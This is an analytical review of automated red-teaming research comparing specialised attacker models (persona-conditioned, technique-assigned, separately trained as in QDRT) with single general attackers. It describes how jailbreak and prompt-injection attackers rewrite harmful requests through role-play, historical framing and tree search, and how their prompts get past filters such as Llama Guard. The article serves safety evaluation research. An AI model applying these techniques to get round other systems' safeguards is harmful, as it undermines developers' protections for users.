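# Do Specialised Attacker Models Find More AI Failures Than One General Attacker?

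## What the question compares

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its failures before others do. By the 1960s, the US military was using the term for exercises in which one side modelled the Soviet Union, and the term later spread to computer security. Companies that build generative AI now red-team their models too. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six such exercises and found three kinds of team: handpicked subject experts, crowds of paid workers or event visitors, and language models. It also found that testers with limited time kept returning to risk areas where harmful output was easy to produce, and that harder areas could go untested.

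Attacker models drift in much the same way. One proposed remedy is to give each attacker a single persona, technique or kind of harm, so that some of them work on attacks that rarely succeed. The rival approach puts the same resources into one attacker strong enough to cover everything. Published results support both approaches, but the studies have often compared different things.

### Attacker, target and judge

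Automated red-teaming repeats three steps. An attacker, usually a language model, writes an input. The target, the model under test, responds. A judge, which is another model or an ordinary program, decides whether the response counts as a failure. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) described and ran these steps in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. A 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model wrote half a million questions, a chatbot built on the same model answered them, and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive.

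That attacker wrote its questions without seeing the chatbot's answers. Later attackers read the response and try again. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's attacker of the same name, which can submit a draft attack to the target, read what the target did, and revise and resubmit the draft many times before settling on a final version. It mainly uses prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material a model reads, such as a search result, so that the model follows them as if they were legitimate commands. The older literature deals more with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse.

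Rewarding an attacker for success encourages it to repeat what works. When Perez and colleagues trained their attacker by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each offensive reply, its success rate rose above 40%, but 78% of its questions came to contain the word "invisible". This narrowing to a few proven techniques is called collapse. It makes the distinction between general and specialised attackers less clear, because this attacker ended up about as narrow as a specialist even though nobody had restricted it.

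### Who attacks, how, and for what

A general attacker knows only that it should make the target fail, and may choose any approach. Designers can narrow it in three respects.

Researchers can specialise an attacker model by giving it a persona. In *Persona Teaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) told their attacker to write as a political strategist, a historical revisionist, a stay-at-home mother or a yoga instructor, each with a short biography. They borrowed the idea from researchers who study human red teams and argue that a tester's background shapes the attacks they think of.

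Researchers can specialise an attacker by specifying how it attacks. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) works through a catalogue of 132 ways to build a prompt injection. For each one, the attacker receives a name, a definition and an example, and must write one short line that uses exactly that construction.

An attacker can also specialise in one type of harm, such as fraud, self-harm or the leaking of private data. Harm and technique vary independently, since an attacker can use role play in a request about weapons or in one about privacy. Many systems specialise their attackers by both harm and technique.

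All of these restrictions can be written into the attacker's prompt, which takes minutes to change and costs almost nothing, or they can be trained into the attacker. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) trained four copies of the small model GPT-2 as attackers and divided eleven attack styles among them. The reward for an attack is the product of the judge's unsafety score for the response, the probability that the response falls in the requested harm category, and the probability that the prompt shows the requested style. An attack that succeeds in the wrong style therefore gets a low reward. Every 400 training steps, the system reassigns the styles, giving each attacker those it already produces most. These specialists are fairly broad, since each covers two or three styles and all fourteen harm categories, and its prompt still names the category and style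 wanted on each attempt.

"General" is a matter of degree too. Deng and colleagues' baseline already gives its attacker a harm category and an attack style. Their experiment therefore measures what a persona adds to an attacker that is already narrow in two other respects, and doesn't directly test personas against an attacker that chooses freely.

### Three comparisons under one name

The simplest experiment compares one specialist with one general attacker. Damianakis and Psounis cite an example from Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios at 150 attempts. When the attacker could use only one technique, which disguises planted text as part of the conversation's own structure, the model withstood it in 36%. The unrestricted attacker had evidently missed some successful attacks that used this technique. But the result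 depends on which technique the testers chose, and a specialist confined to a weak one would presumably have done worse than the general attacker. The result also does not show how many other weaknesses the specialist missed.

A developer with a fixed sum to spend faces a different choice, between a team of specialists and one general attacker with the same total budget. If ten specialists each receive the general attacker's budget, the team has ten times the resources and may win for that reason alone. Equalising budgets also requires choosing a unit. In the experiments of Damianakis and Psounis, 529 attempts by their own attacker used as much computing as 41 attempts by a rival trained with reinforcement learning, including the rival's training, or 32 attempts by another rival that draws on a library of strategies. Equal numbers of attempts would have favoured the attackers that use more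 computing per attempt, so their main comparison equalises total computing.

A team of specialists might also win only because it has several members. Separate runs of the same general attacker start afresh, make different early discoveries and may collapse onto different attacks, so together they could find more failures than one run. To credit specialisation itself, an experiment has to compare the specialists with an equal number of copies of the general attacker, giving each member the same resources. This is the most demanding of the three designs, and a win over a single general attacker is not a substitute for it.

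### Success rate and coverage

The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), but its definition varies. Deng and colleagues divide successful attacks by all attempts. They also report the share of ten-attempt rounds with at least one success. The two figures for the same run of their baseline are 11% and 44%. Wallace and colleagues count the share of test scenarios in which at least one attack worked, and plot it against the number of queries to the target. Damianakis and Psounis do the same and include the attempt limit in the name, as ASR@k.

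The gap between these definitions can be larger than any difference between attackers. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% with 392 tries at each harmful request, and another scored 31% with one try. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone reporting a best-of-K score show that the method beats resampling the unaltered request.

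ASR also counts the tenth use of a trick as much as the first. Coverage is the share of a fixed list of failure or technique types that an attacker reached. Damianakis and Psounis count a type once at least one attack using it has succeeded. Wang and colleagues count a type once the attacker has produced any prompt belonging to it, successful or not, and separately score how unsafe the responses were. *ASPIRE* (2026), a red-teaming system for AI agents, instead counts distinct combinations of consequence, method and environment. According to Damianakis and Psounis, a version of ASPIRE that only refined attacks it already had achieved a higher ASR than a version that only explored (45.5% against 40.0%), but found fewer distinct vulnerabilities (24 against 81). Finer measures of variety exist, but these results already show that the attacker that succeeds more often can find fewer kinds of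 failure.

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) introduced the grid from which many of the lists now in use descend. The grid crosses ten risk categories with ten attack styles, and each of its hundred cells keeps the most effective prompt found for that combination. On every iteration, the system draws a prompt from the grid, then picks a destination cell, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak. An attacker model rewrites the prompt twice, once to fit the new risk category and once to fit the new style. If the result differs enough from the original prompt, the target answers it, and a judge compares that answer with the one the cell's current prompt produced. The cell keeps whichever prompt drew the less safe answer.

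After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked against Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models of seven and eight billion parameters. Samvelyan and colleagues call this figure an attack success rate. It is also close to a measure of coverage, because each cell holds one prompt and so about 92 of the hundred cells held a working attack. It falls short of one because the system files each prompt under the category and style given to the attacker, without checking that the prompt fits them. Damianakis and Psounis, who name the grid as the precedent for their own coverage measure, instead label each successful attack afterwards from its text alone.

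Results from the grid were also an early hint that specialists may do worse in isolation. In one variant of the experiment, each cell could improve only its own prompt, like a hundred specialists who never share their work. The full system, which could use a prompt about one crime as the seed for a prompt about another, outperformed this variant.

### The expected number of failure types

The effect of dividing the work can be put in a formula. Let p_ij be the chance that attacker i finds failure type j on one attempt, and b_i the number of attempts attacker i makes. The attacker misses type j every time with probability (1 − p_ij)^(b_i). Multiplying over all attackers gives the chance that the whole team misses it, and one minus that product is the chance that somebody finds it. Adding up over types gives the expected number found:

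Σ_j [ 1 − Π_i (1 − p_ij)^(b_i) ]

Restricting an attacker to one failure type should raise its p_ij for that type and lower it for the others, often to zero. Whether specialising helps depends on the size of these changes. As an invented example, suppose a target has two failure types, A and B. A general attacker finds A on 10% of attempts and B on 1%. One specialist finds only A, on 12% of attempts, and another finds only B, on 5%.

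| Line-up (invented figures) | Total attempts | Chance of finding A | Chance of finding B | Expected types | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General attacker | 40 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 1.32 | 4.4 |
| Specialist in A alone | 40 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 | 4.8 |
| Specialist in B alone | 40 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 2.0 |
| Both specialists, 20 attempts each | 40 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 1.56 | 3.4 |
| General attacker | 400 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.98 | 44 |
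| Both specialists, 200 attempts each | 400 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 34 |

With 40 attempts, the pair of specialists finds more types of failure than the general attacker but has fewer successes, because half the pair's effort goes to B, where success is rare, while the general attacker mostly repeats A. The specialist in A has the highest success rate but finds fewer types than the general attacker. At 400 attempts, the pair's advantage in types found almost disappears, because even a 1% chance per attempt is very likely to produce at least one success. A study that reports results for only a small budget, or only a large one, can therefore be misleading.

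If there is also a third type, C, which nobody thought to assign to a specialist and which the general attacker finds on 1% of attempts, the general attacker leads at 40 attempts, with 1.65 types to the specialists' 1.56. It would lead at that point if it found C at any rate above about 0.7%. At 400 attempts it leads by 2.96 to 2.00, and more attempts would not help the specialists because none of them looks for C. The case for dividing the work among specialists therefore depends heavily on how good the list of assigned types is.

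Under the formula, two copies of the general attacker with 20 attempts each do exactly as well as one copy with 40. This no longer holds when attackers collapse. In another invented example, suppose the general attacker repeats its first successful trick for the rest of the run. One run of 40 attempts then finds 0.99 types on average, while two runs of 20 find 1.13 between them, even though neither copy is specialised.

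Software testers debated a version of this problem for decades. They compared partition testing, which divides a program's possible inputs into regions and tests each one, with random testing, which draws inputs from the whole set. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) recounts the debate, including a formula by Duran and Ntafos that is the one-attacker case of the sum above. Duran and Ntafos found in their experiments that partition testing was only slightly better. Hamlet and Taylor varied the conditions and again found little difference, and Weyuker and Jeng showed that the result depends on the failure rate in each region.

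*PSALM* (2025) describes the proportional sampling strategy, which gives each region tests in proportion to its size. If a region makes up a share s of all inputs and a fraction θ of its inputs fail, n random tests miss the failure with probability (1 − sθ)^n, and n proportionally allocated tests miss it with probability (1 − θ)^(sn). Proportional testing is therefore never more likely to miss the failure than random testing, though it helps very little when θ is small. This guarantee requires that the regions cover all inputs and that the tester knows their sizes. Nobody has such figures for the ways a language model can fail. Partition testing also doesn't account for a specialist being better or worse at its task than the general attacker would be in the same region.

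All these formulas also assume that attempts are independent and that the chances of success stay fixed, but the baseline figures that Deng and colleagues report suggest otherwise. If each attempt had an independent 11% chance of success, about 69% of ten-attempt rounds would contain at least one success. Only 44% did, so the successes were clustered. An attacker that learns from its failures also changes its own chances as it goes. They rise when it turns a near miss into a hit and fall for everything it neglects once it has collapsed. Böhme met the same difficulty with an adaptive program for finding software bugs. Ten minutes into one run, the program had exercised 70.5% of the code under test. Böhme estimated that it would reach 71.7% five minutes later, but it reached 83.3%.

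## The case for attackers given a persona

Restricting an attacker helps only if it then finds failures that a less restricted attacker would miss or rarely find. Supporters of personas argue that a persona helps an attacker do this. People with different backgrounds suspect different weaknesses in a system, and they ask for the same thing in different words and for different stated reasons. Whether a model refuses depends partly on that framing. An attacker without a persona may know many techniques but write in a narrow range of voices, and so miss failures that occur only when requests are written in other voices.

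Deng and colleagues object that automated red-teaming varies the harm and style of an attack without considering who the attacker is supposed to be. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting (PCAP)* (Morasso, Halimi and colleagues, 2026) adds that existing systems miss attacks that rely on a backstory or professional jargon. A companion paper, *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (Morasso, Hameed and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of attacks that exploit people's trust in doctors or teachers.

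*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) argues that adding a few entries to a list of attack styles would not give the same benefit as using personas. A list names each style in advance, whereas a persona is a short description from which the attacker model works out a tone, a motive, a situation and a pretext as it writes. If this is right, personas partly answer the objection that specialists never find a type of failure nobody thought to assign, because a persona narrows the attacker without telling it which failure to look for.

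Deng and colleagues also give a reason to use personas that doesn't depend on success rates. They want to know whether a model refuses the same request as reliably when it seems to come from a pensioner in the countryside, a parent at home with children or someone whose first language isn't English. A model that refuses some voices and not others has a defect. A persona whose attacks fail is therefore as informative as one whose attacks succeed, and Deng and colleagues recommend that testers report both. A general attacker wouldn't show this, since it needs only one voice that works. But a fair comparison has to keep the request fixed while the voice changes, and in the experiments so far the attacker rewrites both.

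Findings about human testers can motivate giving personas to language models, but they can't show that the method works. In 2025 Deng and colleagues cautioned that their method does not try to reproduce how people with the personas' identities would really attack, and that the personas can be stereotyped.

### How PersonaTeaming works

PersonaTeaming adds personas to an existing attacker, *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025), which extends Rainbow Teaming's grid of risk categories and attack styles. In each round, RainbowPlus picks a stored prompt and a new combination of category and style. An attacker model rewrites the prompt in several ways to fit the combination, and a filter removes rewrites that are too similar in wording. The target answers the rest, and a judge model estimates the probability that each answer is unsafe. RainbowPlus keeps every prompt that scores above 0.6 in the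 grid, whereas Rainbow Teaming kept only one per cell.

After 1,000 rounds against the small model Ministral 8B, Dang and colleagues' system, RainbowPlus, had about 10,400 prompts, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. Both systems scored about 0.84 for word-level diversity, a measure of how few individual words the prompts share. On HarmBench, a collection of 400 harmful requests, RainbowPlus succeeded with an average of 81.1% of requests across twelve models, but ten of those were older open models with around seven billion parameters. Its success rate was 29.0% against GPT-4o mini and 6.0% against GPT-4.1 nano, the two commercial models.

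PersonaTeaming starts with a written description of the attacker. Its "expert" personas have a name, age, occupation, location, professional background and typical behaviour. Its "ordinary user" personas have more demographic detail, including religion, politics and wealth, because Deng and colleagues also wanted to find harms that arise in everyday use. Some expert descriptions also include tactics. For example, the political strategist's skills include psychological manipulation and using digital platforms to spread targeted misinformation.

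The attacker model then receives a harmful request and the persona, with instructions to write a new version of the request that fits how this person thinks and communicates. In most conditions, it also applies RainbowPlus's usual rewriting by category and style. In one successful attack, it wrote as the stay-at-home mother and asked how to argue for keeping a gun at home despite legal restrictions.

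PersonaTeaming can also write its own personas. A model reads the current prompt and invents a person who should be good at producing harmful variations of it. A second model call rates the new persona and the current one from 0 to 1 for how well they suit the prompt, based on their expertise, their behaviour and whether they offer an unusual angle. The system keeps the persona with the higher rating. Ties go to the new one, which, according to Deng and colleagues, stops the system from settling on a single favourite over a long run. Because the ratings are predictions and the generator does not use the results of earlier attacks, it cannot learn that a persona it rates highly keeps failing.

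### What the personas added

The 2025 experiment compared nine conditions. One was RainbowPlus alone. Four added a fixed persona, and two added personas that the system generated during the run, either experts or ordinary users. In the last two, generated personas replaced RainbowPlus's instructions about category and style. Each condition ran for 200 rounds of ten prompts, or 2,000 prompts, and used the same selection of HarmBench requests. GPT-4o wrote the attacks, answered them and judged the answers.

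In their 2026 paper, Deng and colleagues report results under the same nine conditions for six targets: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, two sizes of Qwen2.5, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. GPT-4o remained the attacker and judge. In the table, ASR is the share of all prompts that worked, and the next column gives the share of rounds with at least one success.

| Condition | ASR, GPT-4o | Rounds with a success, GPT-4o | Word diversity, GPT-4o | Mean ASR, six targets | Mean word diversity, six targets |
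|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus alone | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.153 | 0.592 |
| With political strategist | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.210 | 0.553 |
| With historical revisionist | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.257 | 0.580 |
| With stay-at-home mother | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.143 | 0.565 |
| With yoga instructor | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.133 | 0.633 |
| With generated experts | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.223 | 0.632 |
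| With generated ordinary users | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.160 | 0.670 |
| Generated experts only | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.190 | 0.510 |
| Generated ordinary users only | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.142 | 0.535 |

The historical revisionist, a historian who challenges Western accounts of the Cold War, was the most successful persona against GPT-4o. It raised the number of working prompts from about 220 to about 560, and the number of rounds with a success from 88 to 156. Generated experts did almost as well by ASR, with about 460 working prompts, but these came from only 94 rounds, barely more than the baseline of 88. Since each round works on one combination of harm and style, the number of rounds with a success is a better measure of breadth.

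Both fixed experts made the prompts more alike in wording. Deng and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary that every prompt from the same persona shares, and generating a new persona each round avoided the effect. When they compared numerical representations of the prompts' meaning, the historical revisionist's successful attacks were about as varied as the baseline's. Neither kind of measure counts the harms or techniques for which an attack succeeded, so the results can't show whether personas found kinds of failure that RainbowPlus missed.

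Ordinary-user personas did much less well than expert personas. The 2025 paper states that every persona added to RainbowPlus raised both success measures, but its own table shows the yoga instructor succeeding in 40% of rounds, below the baseline's 44%. Across six target models, both fixed ordinary users had a lower mean ASR than RainbowPlus alone. Generated ordinary users scored slightly higher than RainbowPlus alone, at 0.160 against 0.153, but that lead comes entirely from GPT-4o, and the averages on the other five models are equal at 0.162. Ordinary users did add variety of wording, and the generated ones had the highest diversity score of any condition.

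Deng and colleagues suggest that demographic details make prompts more varied, while stated motives and goals make them more successful. Their results fit this explanation, but their expert and ordinary-user personas differ in several ways at once, including the tactical skills written into some descriptions. An experiment could separate the effects of background and motive by varying one while keeping the other fixed.

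The best persona, a historian, may also owe some of its gain to historical framing alone. RainbowPlus's list of attack styles already included historical scenarios, which move a harmful request into the past. The words most typical of its successful prompts against GPT-4o included "historical figures", "prohibition" and "era". A historian persona leads the attacker to use this framing repeatedly. Deng and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance, and reply that the persona produced a wider range of variations than the style did. But the nine conditions didn't include a persona-free attacker told to use historical framing every time, so nobody knows how much of the gain that instruction alone would have produced.

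Two other results make this explanation more plausible. Six of the ten terms most typical of the stay-at-home mother's successes also concerned the past, such as "1920s" and "great depression", so historical framing seems to explain much of that persona's success too. The revisionist also helped much more on one model family than the other, raising ASR by 17 points on GPT-4o and 14 on GPT-4o mini, but by only 3 on each of the two Gemini models. Generated experts did better than the revisionist on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the political strategist did better on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a developer who chose a single persona from the GPT-4o results would not have chosen the best one for either Gemini model.

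In the last two conditions, personas replace the grid. When the attacker used only generated personas of ordinary users, 21% of its prompts succeeded against Qwen2.5 72B, about twice the baseline's rate, but their diversity score fell to 0.10. Deng and colleagues report that the prompts had converged on near-copies of the original requests, so on this model, barely changed requests seem to have worked more often than RainbowPlus's rewrites. The personas did not prevent this convergence, and Deng and colleagues conclude that an attacker also needs the grid.

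### Personas in a tree search

PCAP tests personas with a different kind of attacker, one that pursues a single harmful goal and revises its prompts as it goes. It extends a search method from *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023). The attacker writes several variants of each prompt, and a filter drops those that have strayed from the goal, which saves queries to the target. The target answers the rest, a judge scores each answer, and the highest-scoring prompts go forward to the next round, where the attacker can use the earlier answers and scores. *Tree of Attacks* found working attacks on models including GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o for more than 80% of the harmful requests it tried, with fewer queries than earlier methods.

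In Morasso and colleagues' experiments, the attacker writes three variants per prompt and carries forward at most ten prompts. It stops when the judge gives an answer the top score of 10, or after ten rounds. PCAP runs six of these searches in parallel, one for each persona, and stops them all when one succeeds.

A model writes each persona around demographic details such as age, job and country of birth, and adds a backstory, areas of expertise and hobbies. The papers describe curious students and domain experts as well as malicious actors, but in practice the model writes a benign and a malicious character each time, and PCAP discards the benign one. A second model then rewords the harmful goal to fit the persona's circumstances.

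PCAP also assigns each persona two strategy cards at random from a set of twelve. Each card describes a technique, such as role-play, persuasion or splitting a request into parts, and gives examples with a short explanation of why they work. PCAP's attackers are therefore specialised by technique as well as by persona.

The target was GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. The same model also wrote the personas and judged the answers. On a sample of answers, its verdicts agreed moderately well with those of one human annotator (a kappa of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Morasso and colleagues used 50 harmful goals and five attacker models, and averaged the results of three runs. ASR here is the share of goals for which the search found at least one working prompt. The final column of the table is the number of working prompts divided by the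 number of queries. In each cell, the first figure is for Tree of Attacks and the second is for PCAP.

| Attacker model | ASR | Working prompts per goal | Queries per goal | Working prompts per 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.7% → 97.3% | 0.72 → 2.98 | 56.2 → 90.3 | 1.28 → 3.30 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 88.7% → 98.7% | 1.05 → 1.98 | 37.2 → 169.1 | 2.83 → 1.17 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 41.0% → 98.0% | 0.43 → 2.41 | 69.5 → 135.6 | 0.62 → 1.78 |
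| Kimi K2.5 | 94.0% → 100% | 1.24 → 4.18 | 29.8 → 88.0 | 4.16 → 4.75 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 69.3% → 99.3% | 0.79 → 2.49 | 53.1 → 99.1 | 1.49 → 2.51 |

PCAP did better than the plain search with every attacker model, and the gain was largest for the models that had done worst in the plain search. Of the 437 PCAP prompts that succeeded with Llama as the attacker, 418 also got past Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens for unsafe content. Morasso and colleagues give no matching transfer figures for Tree of Attacks, so it is unclear whether the personas helped the prompts transfer. They went on to use PCAP's attacks as training data for defences.

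Morasso and colleagues tested cards and personas separately with two attacker models. Adding only the cards to Tree of Attacks raised ASR by 34.7 points with Llama and 7.3 points with Granite 3.3 8B. The full method raised it by 39.6 and 10 points in the main results. The cards, which give instructions about technique, therefore account for most of the rise in ASR. But they had already brought ASR to about 92% with Llama and 96% with Granite, so the personas could add little more.

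Adding only personas mainly increased the number of working prompts per goal, by 1.42 with Llama and 0.42 with Granite. Morasso and colleagues infer that personas broaden the search while cards make it more precise. But adding personas also meant running six searches instead of one. With six searches, more prompts are in progress when the first success ends the run, so there would probably be more working prompts per goal even if all six searches had the same persona, or none.

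PCAP's successful attacks also used a wider mix of techniques. GPT-OSS 120B sorted the successful prompts by technique, and Morasso and colleagues used a chi-square measure to compare each technique's share with an even share. A perfectly even mix scores zero, and higher scores mean a less even mix. The average score was 6.38 for Tree of Attacks and 1.87 for PCAP. Tree of Attacks relied heavily on role-play. Role-play still made up 30–50% of PCAP's successful prompts in most cases, but persuasion, historical framing and imaginary scenarios were much more common than in Tree of Attacks.

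The prompts printed by Morasso and colleagues suggest that this shift comes more from the cards than from the personas. The researchers instruct the attacker to use only its assigned techniques, so assigning the cards at random would spread the attacks over many techniques whatever the personas. Their sorting instructions also count a prompt as role-play only if it tells the target to play a part, so an attacker that merely introduces itself as a smuggler or a nurse does not add to the role-play total. The wider mix does improve coverage, but it mostly supports giving attackers different techniques rather than different personas.

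### The cost of six searches

Six searches use more queries than one. In PCAP's results, working prompts per query rose about 2.6-fold with Llama, 2.9-fold with Granite 4.0 H Tiny and 1.7-fold with Mixtral, but hardly at all with Kimi. With Granite 3.3 8B they fell by more than half, because PCAP used 4.5 times as many queries to find less than twice as many working prompts. Extra queries therefore can't explain the whole improvement with Llama or Granite 4.0 H Tiny, but they could with Granite 3.3 8B.

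Morasso and colleagues accept that PCAP uses more queries but argue that the gains are worth it. They advise developers with weaker attacker models to use fewer personas. With two cards each, three personas were enough to reach an ASR of about 95% with Llama, Tiny and Mixtral, and using up to fifteen added only a few percentage points.

PCAP can also reduce the number of queries by comparing its candidate prompts before querying the target and discarding those too close in meaning to another. Morasso and colleagues put the reduction at 40–50%. Compared with the main results, it is 32% with Llama, 43% with Granite 3.3 8B and 48% with Tiny.

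This pruned version gives the best available comparison at similar budgets. With Tiny, it used 70 queries per goal, almost exactly as many as Tree of Attacks, and succeeded on 96.1% of goals, compared with 41.0% for Tree of Attacks. With Llama, it used 62 queries to the plain search's 56 and succeeded on 94.6% of goals, compared with 57.7%. For these two attackers, the budget objection fails, at least when budget is measured in queries to the target. With Granite 3.3 8B, pruned PCAP reached 87.3%, slightly below the plain search, and still used more than twice as many queries.

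The two methods also differed in a way unrelated to personas. The standard instructions for Tree of Attacks give the attacker a compliant opening sentence to try to elicit from the target. Morasso and colleagues noticed that some attackers focused too heavily on this sentence, so they removed it from PCAP's instructions and ran PCAP again. The table shows the results of that second run. They report no such rerun for Tree of Attacks, whose instructions appear to have kept the sentence.

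The change made a large difference. With the sentence still there, PCAP succeeded on 81.2% of goals with Granite 3.3 8B, compared with 88.7% for Tree of Attacks. It also found fewer working prompts per query than the plain search with three of the five attackers (Granite 3.3 8B, Kimi and Mixtral). With Llama, PCAP kept a clear advantage, reaching an ASR of 96.6% and finding about 1.4 times as many working prompts per query. Some of PCAP's reported efficiency may therefore come from better instructions, which might have helped the plain search too.

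Testing whether the personas themselves help would require six parallel searches with the same cards and instructions but no personas. Morasso and colleagues report no such run. Instead, they calculate what repeated plain searches might have achieved, assuming that Tree of Attacks with Granite 3.3 8B would keep finding about 2.8 working prompts per 100 queries. As they add personas, PCAP with Llama does better than this projection, PCAP with Mixtral roughly matches it, and PCAP with either Granite model falls below it.

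Assuming a constant rate favours the plain search, since repeated runs may find the same attacks again. But the projection is too low in another respect, because Tree of Attacks with Kimi found 4.2 working prompts per 100 queries. The projection also compares personas on one attacker model with a plain search on another. It estimates only the number of working prompts, not how many of the 50 goals six plain searches would have achieved.

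## The case for training several specialist attackers

A persona or an assigned technique changes an attacker's instructions but not the model. Training changes the model, and each rewarded success makes it more likely to repeat the same kind of attack. Supporters of trained specialists therefore want several attackers with separate weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each attacker may still collapse into repeating a few attacks, but only within its own specialty, and training one on role-play can't overwrite what another has learned about slang.

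Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Red-Bandit* that a single attacker covering every style would need longer training and might forget some styles while learning others. Adding a specialist takes one short training run and leaves the existing specialists untouched.

Recent evidence suggests that a single attacker rewarded only for success narrows its range of attacks, which is the problem specialists are meant to solve. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) rewarded a 14-billion-parameter attacker only for success and gave it no instructions about technique, while the target learned to refuse the attacks that worked. After 24 updates, the attacker's first-attempt success rate against the original target had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points in three runs, but its attacks on any one harmful request kept only 61–63% of their original spread in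 meaning. In two of the runs, variety rose before it fell, so a shorter experiment could have missed the narrowing. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) first reported this effect, which Tava reproduced.

### How QDRT trains its specialists

Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming (QDRT) is the most direct test of separately trained specialists. In it, Wang and colleagues divide eleven attack styles among four copies of GPT-2. They cross the styles with fourteen risk categories, such as violent crime, privacy and elections, to make a grid of 154 cells. The categories come from Llama Guard 3. Ten of the styles come from Rainbow Teaming, and the eleventh is an undisguised request.

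The attacker first learns to reproduce existing attack prompts, given the category and style of each prompt's cell. Reinforcement learning follows. At each step, an attacker receives a cell from its share of the grid and either writes a new prompt or, about half the time, learns from a stored one. Llama Guard 3 scores the target's reply for harm and category, and a second judge scores the prompt for style. The reward is the product of these three scores, so a prompt that scores 0.9 for harm and 0.9 for category but 0.1 for style gets a reward of about 0.08.

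Each cell also has its own store of past prompts, called a replay buffer. Once the buffer is full, a new prompt can only replace a less harmful one from the same cell. With a single shared buffer, prompts from the easiest cells could push out all the others.

Wang and colleagues divide the grid by style because a style usually carries over easily from one harm to another. The first assignment is random. At each later reassignment, the attackers take turns receiving the unassigned style they produce most often. This rule ignores whether the attacks succeed, so an attacker can keep a style it uses often but unsuccessfully.

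### The single attackers it had to beat

Wang and colleagues compared QDRT with two single-model attackers. One was trained with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning method that raises the expected reward. The other was trained with generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) applied to red-teaming in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*.

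A GFlowNet aims to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. Suppose one prompt has a reward of 1 and a hundred others have rewards of 0.5. An attacker that maximises reward would always write the first prompt. A perfectly trained GFlowNet would write it about 2% of the time, because the rewards add up to 51. If R(x) is the reward for prompt x, p(x) the attacker's probability of writing it and Z an estimate of the total reward over all prompts, training minimises

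[log Z + log p(x) − log R(x)]²

The reward combines the harmfulness of the target's reply with the fluency of the prompt. Lee and colleagues then train a fresh copy of the attacker on all the prompts that passed both a harmfulness threshold and a fluency threshold, giving every prompt equal weight.

A GFlowNet can still collapse, because it has to find a prompt before it can learn to generate it in proportion to its reward. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) found that GFlowNet attackers concentrated on a few harm categories even when their prompts scored high on the usual measure of variety in meaning. The examples they give all ask how to find somebody's home address or location.

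### Results on the grid

The main experiment used three target models with seven to nine billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues ran each reinforcement-learning method five times. Coverage here includes cells in which no attack worked. QD-Score is the sum of the best prompt's harm score in each occupied cell, with a maximum of 154. The table gives coverage, with QD-Score in brackets.

| Attacker | Prompt names the cell | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
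|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, supervised training only | No | 60% (52.2) | 69% (51.9) | 73% (80.0) |
| One, supervised training only | Yes | 75% (64.0) | 83% (66.3) | 82% (101.1) |
| One, REINFORCE | No | 58% (64.2) | 58% (63.9) | 68% (81.2) |
| One, GFlowNets | No | 74% (80.2) | 75% (77.0) | 80% (101.3) |
| Four, QDRT | Yes | 96% (102.2) | 98% (93.9) | 98% (130.2) |

QDRT reached nearly every cell and had a QD-Score 22–29% higher than GFlowNets. REINFORCE raised the QD-Score slightly above its starting point but lost coverage on all three targets, as one would expect of an attacker that collapses.

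Wang and colleagues say that all methods had the same number of evaluations and training steps. QDRT finished in about 48 hours, compared with about 112 for the single attackers, because its models can train in parallel.

QDRT's higher QD-Score comes mostly from filling more cells. Dividing each score by the number of occupied cells gives averages of 0.69 for QDRT and 0.70 for GFlowNets on Llama, 0.62 and 0.67 on Gemma, and 0.86 and 0.82 on Qwen. QDRT's average may include harder cells that GFlowNets never reached, so a similar average is still a good result.

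Neither number measures how many attacks worked. On Gemma, QDRT's roughly 151 occupied cells have a total score of 93.9. If any score above 0.5 counts as a success, between 37 and 151 of those attacks could have worked. Wang and colleagues also plot the share of prompts that score above each threshold. QDRT's share falls most slowly as the threshold rises, so failed prompts don't account for its whole lead.

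QDRT's lead also held when a different model judged the styles. GPT-4.1 identified the styles in this experiment, so Wang and colleagues had Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model they had not used in training, relabel them. With the new labels, QDRT's QD-Score was 25–34% higher than that of GFlowNets.

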